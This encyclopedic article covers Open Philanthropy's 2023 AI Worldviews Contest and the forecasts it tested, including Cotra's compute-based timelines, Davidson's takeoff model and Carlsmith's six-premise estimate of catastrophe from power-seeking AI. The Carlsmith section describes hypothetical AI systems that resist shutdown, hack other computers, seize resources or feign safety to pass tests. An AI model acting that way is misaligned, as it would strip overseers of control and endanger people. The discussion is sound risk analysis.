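# The Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest and the reports it set out to test

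## How the contest was set against Open Philanthropy's own estimates

The Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest was an essay competition that ran from March to May 2023. Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 for essays that would influence what its staff believed about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. The funder makes grants in global health, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness, AI safety and other fields. Its largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

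In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) defined AGI as AI that people can train quickly and affordably to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They called the concept "notoriously thorny" and said they were really interested in the threat from advanced AI. They therefore also welcomed essays about related concepts such as human-level AI, transformative AI (roughly, AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) and PASTA, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that automates scientific and technological advance.

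An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second part of this definition is less clear than the first. David Johnston, a commenter on the announcement, asked whether a future merely much worse than it could have been would count. Jason Schukraft replied that this was debatable, and that entrants could keep to more recognisable disasters such as extinction, unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. Entrants could also write about losing control of a whole population of AGI systems, not just a single one.

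### The Future Fund's prize

The contest had a predecessor. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would change its assumptions about AI. In announcing the competition, Nick Beckstead gave the fund's position as single numbers: a 20% chance of AGI by January 1, 2043, a 60% chance by 2100, and, if AGI arrived by 2070, a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its potential through loss of control. These were his own probabilities, not necessarily those of the team or its backers. He meant them as fair betting odds, at which a person would be roughly indifferent between the two sides of a bet.

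The fund promised $500,000 for published analysis that moved the 2043 figure down to 10% or up to 45%, or the catastrophe figure down to 7% or up to 35%. Moving either figure below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. Beckstead preferred large shifts because they would have clearer consequences for grants and be easier to recognise. People who already agreed with the fund could still win $200,000 by writing a new standard reference on one of the questions. Beckstead listed Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report and Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, both written for Open Philanthropy, among past works that would have qualified.

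The rival fund's numbers under test drew largely on Open Philanthropy's own work, including those two reports. Beckstead found Carlsmith's estimates of the risk reasonable, though perhaps somewhat low in total. For timelines, Beckstead drew on Cotra and on a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 based on very general considerations about how long ambitious research takes. Beckstead acknowledged "heavily citing" Open Philanthropy's work.

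In November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's team resigned, so the Future Fund's contest prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, wrote that many people had already put serious work into their entries and that Open Philanthropy did not want that work to go to waste. The new contest would have the same purpose as the Future Fund's, with less money, different judges and a different way of picking winners. Work first published on or after September 23, 2022, the day the Future Fund announced its contest, was eligible.

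### Questions, prizes and scoring

Entrants had to choose one of two questions:

1. What is the probability of AGI by January 1, 2043?
2. If AGI is developed by 2070, how likely is an existential catastrophe that comes about because people lose control of an AGI system?

The answers to the two questions cannot be multiplied to give an overall risk, because the first concerns AGI by 2043 and the second is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. The second question also set no date by which the catastrophe had to occur. Mitchell Reynolds, a prospective entrant, pointed this out and proposed the end of the century as a cutoff.

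There were two first prizes of $50,000, two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000. The organisers set no word limit but warned that they would find it harder to engage with anything over 5,000 words. Prizes would go to the essays that did most to "substantively inform" the thinking of a panel of Open Philanthropy employees. On the contest page, Open Philanthropy listed three ways to do this. An essay could change a panelist's central estimate. It could change the shape of a panelist's probability distribution, for example by moving weight towards the earliest years, which might matter for strategy even if the central estimate stayed the same. Or it could clarify a concept or identify a crux (a point that a disagreement depends on) and so show what research to do next, even if nobody's probabilities changed.

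Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* set out three rounds of judging. In the first, one or two judges would grade blind and check only that each entry was in good faith. To pass, an essay had to be original, written by a human and at least 500 words long. It also had to address the question and engage critically with the relevant academic literature. In the second round, one to four judges would choose at least 24 finalists, and in the third, one to eight judges would choose the six winners. The rules mention blind grading only for the first round.

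In the later rounds, judges gave each essay two scores from 0 to 10, one for uncovering considerations that changed their beliefs about AGI by 2043 or the threat from AGI (67% of the total) and one for clarifying the underlying concepts (33%). These weights fit a little awkwardly with the third way of informing a judge, because an essay that brought perfect clarity but changed no beliefs would, if the criteria are read literally, score 3.3 out of 10, while one that earned 5 on both counts would score 5. Judges did not separately score whether the argument was correct.

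### The panel's starting point

For its earlier prize, the Future Fund published a single estimate for entrants to challenge. Open Philanthropy instead published the spread of its judges' credences. The table below compares the two.

| Question | Future Fund's estimate | Shift that would have earned $500,000 | Panel's credences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | down to 10% or up to 45% | about 10% to about 45% |
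| Existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | down to 7% or up to 35% | about 5% to about 50% |

On the first question, the judges' estimates ranged from 10% to 45%, which were exactly the Future Fund's two thresholds. The fund would have paid half a million dollars for a fall of 10 percentage points or a rise of 25 from its own estimate of 20%, while the Open Philanthropy judges already differed by 35. The comparison looks much the same in odds, which treat small probabilities more fairly than percentage points do. Going from 20% to 10% divides the odds by 2.25, and going from 20% to 45% multiplies them by about 3.3, but the odds given by the most and least confident judges differed by a factor of about 7.4. On catastrophe, the judges' estimates ranged from 5% to 50%, a factor of 19 in odds.

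This made it hard to say what would count as changing the panel's mind. A convincing case for 20% by 2043 should raise one judge's estimate, lower another's and leave a third's unchanged. Entrants could not find out which judge held which estimate, because the organisers kept the panel anonymous so that nobody would aim an essay at one person's beliefs. They knew only that it included people from both the Global Health & Wellbeing team and the Longtermism team, which is concerned with humanity's long-run future. If the highest credence in the range was about 45%, no panelist thought AGI by 2043 more likely than not.

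Schukraft and Favaloro referred entrants to Open Philanthropy's published work on AI for the reasoning behind the numbers, writing that this work "broadly represents the views of the panel". In a footnote they specified the research on Open Philanthropy's website and material from Cotra, Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Davidson. The phrase plausibly means that the judges thought about the subject in the same terms: how much computation AGI needs, how quickly that computation becomes affordable, and which steps lead from capable systems to a loss of control. It can hardly mean that they shared the reports' conclusions, because they disagreed so widely.

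### The objection to an all-staff panel

Two days after the launch, the philosopher David Thorstad asked whether Open Philanthropy would consider a broader set of judges. Thorstad wrote that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists in general (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), held "quite strong and niche views" about the future of AI. The contest would be more credible, Thorstad argued, if the judges reflected the field as a whole.

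Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink, adding that most submissions would probably come from people with the same basic worldview as the staff. The judges might also miss an excellent point in a submission from outside that worldview because they did not know its conventions. The organisers had considered outside judges but decided against them, since the contest was meant to update the funder's own thinking and an outsider would find it harder to represent that thinking. Schukraft also mentioned a separate project in which staff were engaging directly with people who disagreed with them about AI risk.

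Another commenter, Larks, defended the panel more bluntly, arguing that Open Philanthropy would gain nothing if an outside judge rewarded an argument it did not find compelling. Thorstad replied that an all-staff panel was the best way to find arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling, but not necessarily arguments that are in fact compelling. Thorstad cited research on group deliberation, in which like-minded, self-selected groups tend to become more extreme, and predicted that contests like this one would mostly confirm what the group already believed. A foundation would ordinarily fill no more than one or two seats with its own people, Thorstad added, allow at least six months for original research, and not discourage papers of normal length. David Mathers went further, suggesting that perhaps the funder should not set policy by its own opinions if a properly diverse group would be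 more likely to get the answer right.

Schukraft's answer is enough if the contest was meant to measure changes in the staff's beliefs, because only the staff can report those. But it doesn't address Thorstad's worry about whether the beliefs would change for good reasons. The Future Fund, which also judged its own competition, had at least partly dealt with this problem. It engaged a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting shorter-term events, who could award money to entries that the fund had wrongly passed over. Beckstead wrote that entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars in a field would be willing to admit to a mistake about it. Open Philanthropy's rules included no similar check on its judges.

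### Whether the reports spoke for the funder

A later dispute concerned what Open Philanthropy had believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, had long thought the funder's estimates far too comfortable. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) gave his account of those beliefs and invited insiders to refute it. In that account, the funder's position centred on Cotra's report, with a median arrival date about 30 years off, and Carlsmith's, with a risk of about 5%. Its staff had said in person that the two reports were representative, and that MIRI should expect roughly these views to govern its chances of a grant. Yudkowsky said that showing people inside the organisation could voice other opinions would not count as a rebuttal. He asked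 for evidence that, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial funding, or that the funder had put its reputation behind such views.

Some replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accepted part of its description. On the LessWrong copy, one respondent with some non-public knowledge agreed that, if the organisation had to be assigned beliefs for around 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and a risk of about 10%. The respondent doubted that these beliefs much influenced technical research grants, and recalled a staff member refusing to share an opinion with grantees for fear that they would adapt to it. The contest's organisers later gave the same reason for keeping the panel anonymous.

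Other replies went further and disputed that the reports represented the views of the people who made the grants. One commenter wrote that most of those working on AI risk grants thought an AI takeover more likely than Carlsmith did. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. Another participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which close associates of the funder took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept quiet, in case it drew others into building AI. If that memory is accurate, the published work may have lagged behind what some influential people privately thought. That would weaken Yudkowsky's account of their beliefs but support the complaint about what the public heard.

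Older evidence suggests that individuals mattered more than any institutional view. Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the funder had designed its process to put major weight on the views of individual leaders and program officers when it chose causes and made grants. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog in *lukeprog's quick takes*, likewise denied that a single institutional view existed. But such a process gives the leaders' opinions more weight, so describing it does not by itself answer Yudkowsky's question about what those opinions were.

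The most substantial reply distinguished what the staff believed from what they acted on. Its writer argued that many of them thought money could do more good in scenarios where AGI came early and was dangerous, so they aimed most AI safety funding at those scenarios, regardless of their median estimates of when AGI would arrive. The writer cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky said that a greater than 10% chance of AGI within 20 years was important to ranking the cause so highly, but acknowledged giving evidence for only some of these claims. A respondent who had overseen the AI risk work from 2016 to 2022 gave a similar account. A 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had felt like plenty to justify urgent action, and the team had spent considerable time asking what it should do if only ten, five or three years remained. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and argued that funders who tell researchers that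 disaster is probably far off and survivable, but that they would like some papers just in case, tend to get papers that do more harm than good.

A funder can expect long timelines and still spend mostly for short ones if its grants do more good when AGI arrives early. Suppose a grant does ten times as much good if AGI arrives within 20 years as it does if AGI arrives later. If the funder gives early arrival a 40% probability, that scenario accounts for about 87% of the grant's expected value (0.4 × 10 = 4, against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6). At 20% it still accounts for about 71%, and at 10% just over half. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and the replies in the thread gave no number. But if the true ratio was close to that, an essay could have moved a judge from the top of the panel's range on the first question to the bottom without changing which scenario most of the money was for.

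## When AI would arrive and how fast: the reports by Cotra and Davidson

The median of about 30 years that Yudkowsky attributed to Open Philanthropy came from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there. Cotra asked when a developer might first be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative" model. The draft carried a notice that it did not represent the funder's institutional view, but it still had influence there. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky called the method "the biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines, meaning the biggest other than his trust in other people's judgment.

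Cotra made the comparison with the Industrial Revolution precise by requiring that copies of a transformative model together make economic growth ten times faster. If people used the model everywhere it was profitable, the world economy would have to grow by 20–30% a year instead of 2–3%. She used computation as her measure partly because it is easy to count and partly because it seemed to be the main thing holding AI back. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, noted in a 2022 summary of her report that many successful methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power.

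### Six guesses at the computation required

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it had taken to "train" one. The answer depends on what counts as training, so she used six guesses, known as biological anchors. The table gives the median requirement for each in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), assuming 2020 algorithms. 1e28 means a one followed by 28 zeros.

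| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network that learns from feedback within minutes | 1e32 | 15% |
| Genome | brain-like computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same network, with feedback over hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
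| Neural network, long horizon | the same network, with feedback over weeks to years | 1e37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 1e21 ancestral animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. She initially put the lifetime anchor at about 1e27 FLOP, then raised it because human-made devices usually perform worse than their natural counterparts, and because such a low figure implied a substantial chance that existing systems were close to being transformative.

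The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight between them. They come from one formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K P*^α

*F* is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set *F* at about 1e16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a network learns. She assumed the same ratio of computation to parameters as in existing networks, which put *P* at about 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. *K* and α are constants that turn the number of parameters into an amount of training data. She set α at 0.8, based mainly on experiments with language models, though research in 2022 suggested a value of 1, which would mean that large models need more data.

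Cotra's largest source of uncertainty was the effective horizon length, *H*, which is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This takes about a second for predicting the next word in a text and, she thought, a few minutes at most for handling a customer-service call. But a transformative model might need abilities that can be judged only after months or years, such as learning a difficult new skill efficiently. She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible. The total computation is proportional to *H*, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more computation.

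If each anchor were a single number, the three requiring the least compute would account for 30% of the probability. The medium-horizon anchor would bring the total to 60%, so the median requirement would be that anchor's value, 3e34 FLOP. Each anchor in Cotra's model is a wide distribution, but this simplification gives a fair idea of her median estimate.

### From computation to a date

Three trends determine when a developer could afford that much. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Together, the trends after 2025 mean that the computation a developer can buy, adjusted for better algorithms,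 grows about 2.5-fold each year. She also set limits on how far prices could fall and algorithms could improve.

The model gave probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Other reasonable inputs gave very different dates. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative assumptions gave a 2% chance by 2036 and a median of 2090, while her aggressive ones gave 45% by 2036. Cotra thought the model probably overstated the chance of very early dates because it left out some bottlenecks. She thought it probably understated the chance of later dates because researchers would have time to find other routes.

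Two years later, Cotra expected transformative AI sooner. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in her earlier estimate) and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

The most important reason she gave in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* was that AI would not need to do as much as she had assumed. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting systems would quickly build AI that could do the rest. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. These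 systems would not have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, so short-horizon training, which takes less computation, looked more plausible. Cotra also found that she had understated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

Contest entrants could compare these figures with the panel's credences for AGI by 2043, which ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Interpolating linearly between Cotra's dates gives a 2020 estimate for 2043 of about a third, well inside that range, and a 2022 estimate of about 53%, higher than any panelist's. But her estimates were for transformative AI, not AGI. The contest defined AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost, whereas by 2022 Cotra was asking mainly about AI that could do AI research. AI that could do AI research could well arrive before AGI, so a judge could have accepted her 53% and still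 given AGI 45%.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

Cotra extrapolated her trends as if AI would play no part in its own development until it was transformative. Her colleague Tom Davidson dropped that assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. He called this period takeoff. "Readily" meant that automating a task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There also had to be enough chips to run the AI in place of the workers.

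Takeoff in this sense concerns what AI could do, and its actual use might lag behind. Davidson called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. It corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. A 5% starting point might reflect a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars, and by 50% the world might already be changing drastically. He thought AI at the endpoint could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to.

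Davidson estimated the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. He measured the distance in effective compute, which is the product of the money spent on a training run, the computation each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a run with the same chips counts as ten times as large.

Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of tasks, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He relied on indirect evidence. GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to get from 20% of tasks to AGI, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in people and chimpanzees suggested a factor of only about 100. If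 the last tasks needed long-horizon training and the first did not, the factor would exceed 100,000.

Assuming no help from AI, a simple calculation gave about eight years to cross the gap, and a more careful one, with more bottlenecks, gave twelve. Davidson then added the feedback. Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks. People can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. AI can also do far more of its own half than people ever did, which raises output further, though the remaining human tasks limit the gain. If AI does a fraction *x* of the work, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*) and, on Davidson's best guess about how much the human tasks limit it, at most 1/(1 − *x*)³. That is a factor of 1.25 to 2 at 20% automation, 2 to 8 at 50%, and 4 to 64 at 75%.

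In the full model, faster research improves chips and algorithms, a growing economy pays for larger training runs, and those runs produce AI that can automate more research. Investment jumps when AI can automate about 6% of tasks and investors "wake up" to its potential. Shortages of equipment and of computing power for experiments slow progress. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff lasted about five years. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs and used his judgment to adjust the results.

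| Percentile | Length of takeoff in the simulations (years) | Davidson's own estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

Davidson's own estimate is wider at both ends than his model's because he allowed for a sudden jump in capabilities, which the model cannot represent, and for delays in collecting data, deploying AI and moving workers to new jobs. He expected the step from AGI to AI far beyond human ability to take less than a year unless people deliberately slowed it.

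The same simulations gave a median date of 2043 for full automation, ten years earlier than Cotra's model, even though Davidson used essentially her distribution for the training requirement. Most of the difference came from AI speeding up its own development and from larger spending. For a fixed AGI requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because useful AI appears earlier and has longer to speed up development.

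A median of 2043 implies a probability of nearly 50% by the contest's date, again just above the panel's highest credence. However, the median came from a model, and Davidson's milestone of automating all cognitive tasks differs slightly from the contest's definition of AGI. He published the report in June 2023, the month after the contest closed.

### What the forecasts got wrong

Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that algorithms for AGI would double in efficiency only every 2.5 years, which turned out to be the weakest number in both models. He called it conservative, since most measurements in particular domains showed a doubling every one or two years, and wrote that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer.

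The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecasts in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He credited Cotra with seeing that progress would come from ever larger amounts of computation, but judged her date about twenty years too late. He drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox that compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. In Alexander's version of the comparison, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold.

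Both had been close on spending and the price of computation, but had not allowed for longer training runs. They had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was 3.0. Because growth rates multiply, the right scale for comparing them is logarithmic, and on that scale this error accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. Without that adjustment, her estimate would have been about 1.7-fold a year, still far below 3.0. Alexander's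 explanation for the gap is that image recognition was an easy task with little room left for improvement, while there was still a lot of room at the frontier of AI.

A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 3e34 FLOP, 300 billion times as much.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow from 1e23 to 3e34 FLOP | Date, counting from 2020 |
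|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's trends after 2025) | 29 | 2049 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for both forecasts) | 21 | 2041 |
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 11 | 2031 |

The first row comes closest to Cotra's published median, so 3.6 may be too high to represent her long-run assumptions. Crox also put the growth rate in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold, compared with a measured rate of about 12-fold.

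With updated inputs, Crox's version of Davidson's model gave full automation around 2030 instead of 2040. Epoch AI's numbers account for only about half of this change, moving the date to late 2034 on their own, although Alexander attributed the change to them. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the training requirement for full automation from 1e36 FLOP to about 2e32. This is much more debatable than replacing a forecast growth rate with a measured one.

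Alexander later passed on another criticism, from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, but did not revise the growth figures. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times worse than the brain, drawing on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about 2020 in particular. The objection is a good one, but the growth rate matters more for the date. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about two and a half years at 2.5-fold growth, and by only one year at 10.7-fold.

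### Whether the method was sound

Some critics had rejected the approach long before anyone could check the growth rates. Researchers had for decades based forecasts on the brain's computing power. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists several, including the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of AGI by 2010, later revised to 2040. In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's version was also fundamentally flawed. By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected the calculation to be made irrelevant by some new paradigm, rather than just more efficient versions of existing algorithms, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920. Yudkowsky also argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first.

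Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report explicitly did not make. In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might come, because training one enormous model is a brute-force route to AI and its cost gives a rough upper limit on how long the wait should be.

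By early 2026 Alexander saw no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had expected, and thought Cotra had been mostly right to expect smooth, measurable progress. Yudkowsky's argument for dates before 2050 still looked right, since it required only one of the two routes to work quickly. Karnofsky's defence of Cotra's estimate as an upper limit is harder to reconcile with her model's probabilities. An upper limit is consistent with AI arriving early, but the model gave AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the median date Alexander saw in current forecasts.

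Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified the source of that overconfidence in a critique written about two years after the report. He objected that the model used single values for the price trend and algorithmic progress, when it should have used distributions that changed over time. Cotra had varied the training requirement across more than ten orders of magnitude but held fixed a growth rate that mattered at least as much. Hobbhahn also argued for shorter timelines because algorithms were improving faster than Cotra had assumed.

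Another defence of Cotra's forecast is that nobody has yet refuted it. Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI timelines, pointed out that Cotra was predicting AI capable of raising world growth to 20–30% a year, enough to more than double the economy within four years. Most economists consider even 6% implausible this century. Barnett still found a median of around 2050 reasonable for that event, and gave his own as about 2045. He is right about the definition, so rapid progress on benchmarks does not settle whether the forecast was wrong. His point does not defend the model's reasoning, though, because the model derived its date from the growth of effective compute, which was much faster than Cotra assumed.

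### Estimates in 2026

Alexander reported in February 2026 that most current estimates for AGI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and supposed that Cotra's timelines had shortened since 2022. He thought then that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. Later that year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revised an earlier forecast for 2026 from slightly slower progress than in 2025 to considerably faster progress, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research.

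The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, now measures that help directly. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, it forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One forecaster estimated that AI was already making coding twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to about twenty times normal speed. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to early 2028. A more cautious colleague gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. An automated coder falls well short of AGI in the contest's sense and is closer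 to the less demanding standard that Cotra adopted in 2022, AI that can take over much of the work of building better AI.

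## How likely a catastrophe is: Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

Open Philanthropy's main published work on the contest's second question, the risk of an existential catastrophe, was *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), by Joe Carlsmith, one of its researchers. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he added a note raising this to above 10%. Like Cotra's report, the report did not represent the funder's views. When Carlsmith posted the text as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described its views as personal, rough and unstable.

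### Why an AI system might seek power

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives. And they plan with a model of the world good enough to predict, for example, what would happen if they had more computing power or stopped people from switching them off. He called these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans but doesn't qualify, because its model covers only a Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to pursue an objective of its own. An APS system can fall well short of AGI, since it needs to excel at only some of these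 tasks.

Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned if its designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives, not a lack of skill. He compares this to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation. Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity. If an AI system running an electrical grid sends power to only one of two towns during a storm, people may suffer, but humans can step in and fix it. The danger comes if the system also hacks into other computers to improve its planning, or resists when people try to take the grid back. A melted-down nuclear plant, though hard to clean up, does not resist in this way.

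The reason to expect such behaviour is that power helps with almost any objective. A system can rarely achieve its aims if someone changes them or shuts it down, and it can usually achieve more with extra money, computers or technology. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. In Carlsmith's version, if an APS system makes plans to pursue objectives its designers did not intend, people should by default expect some of those plans to involve seeking power.

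Carlsmith found a simple example in an experiment by OpenAI, which trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders learned to lock ramps away before the seekers could use them, although they were rewarded only for staying out of sight. Carlsmith acknowledged that this is weak evidence about the real world, and nobody had tried to train the players out of grabbing objects. He treated instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false. For instance, training might produce systems that pursue the wrong objectives but never consider seeking power to achieve them.

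### The six premises

Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six premises, all about events by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
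| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power when deployed than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He had doubts about the incentives mainly because collections of specialised systems, which do not plan strategically, could do most of the work. On alignment, he thought it would be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers need only a system that does not seek power in the circumstances it will meet, and training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve that. A system could pass its tests by pretending to be safe, but Carlsmith considered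 this a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking out for. Such a system would probably need to know whether it was in training or in use, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a separate precondition in its version of the argument.

A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond, so he gave a 35% chance that the damage would never reach that level. Even after a disaster on that scale, he thought it more likely than not that humanity would regain control. He had thought least about the last premise, but he saw little reason to rely on some people's hope that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to value good things.

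When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises.

The contest asked about the risk if AGI is developed by 2070, so the closest comparison leaves out Carlsmith's first premise. The other five multiply to 7.9%, near the bottom of the panel's range of about 5% to 50%. This probably understates his answer to the contest's question. AGI is more capable than the weakest APS systems, and Carlsmith wrote that his numbers would be higher if he assumed sufficiently advanced systems. He also counted only catastrophes that happen by 2070, while the contest set no deadline for one. If AGI arrived in 2068, his estimate would cover only the first two years after that. The least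 worried panelist, at about 5%, was therefore less worried than Carlsmith had been in 2021, even before he revised his estimate.

### Whether multiplying many stages biases the answer

Yudkowsky coined the name "multiple stage fallacy" for a way of getting a low probability for almost anything. A forecaster splits an event into many steps, gives each a cautious-sounding probability and multiplies them. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and six at 90% give 53%. People are reluctant to say 99%, so every added step tends to lower the answer. They may also fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier steps had already happened. For example, if misaligned AI has just done a trillion dollars of damage, people have already badly failed to control it, which should make the next step more likely.

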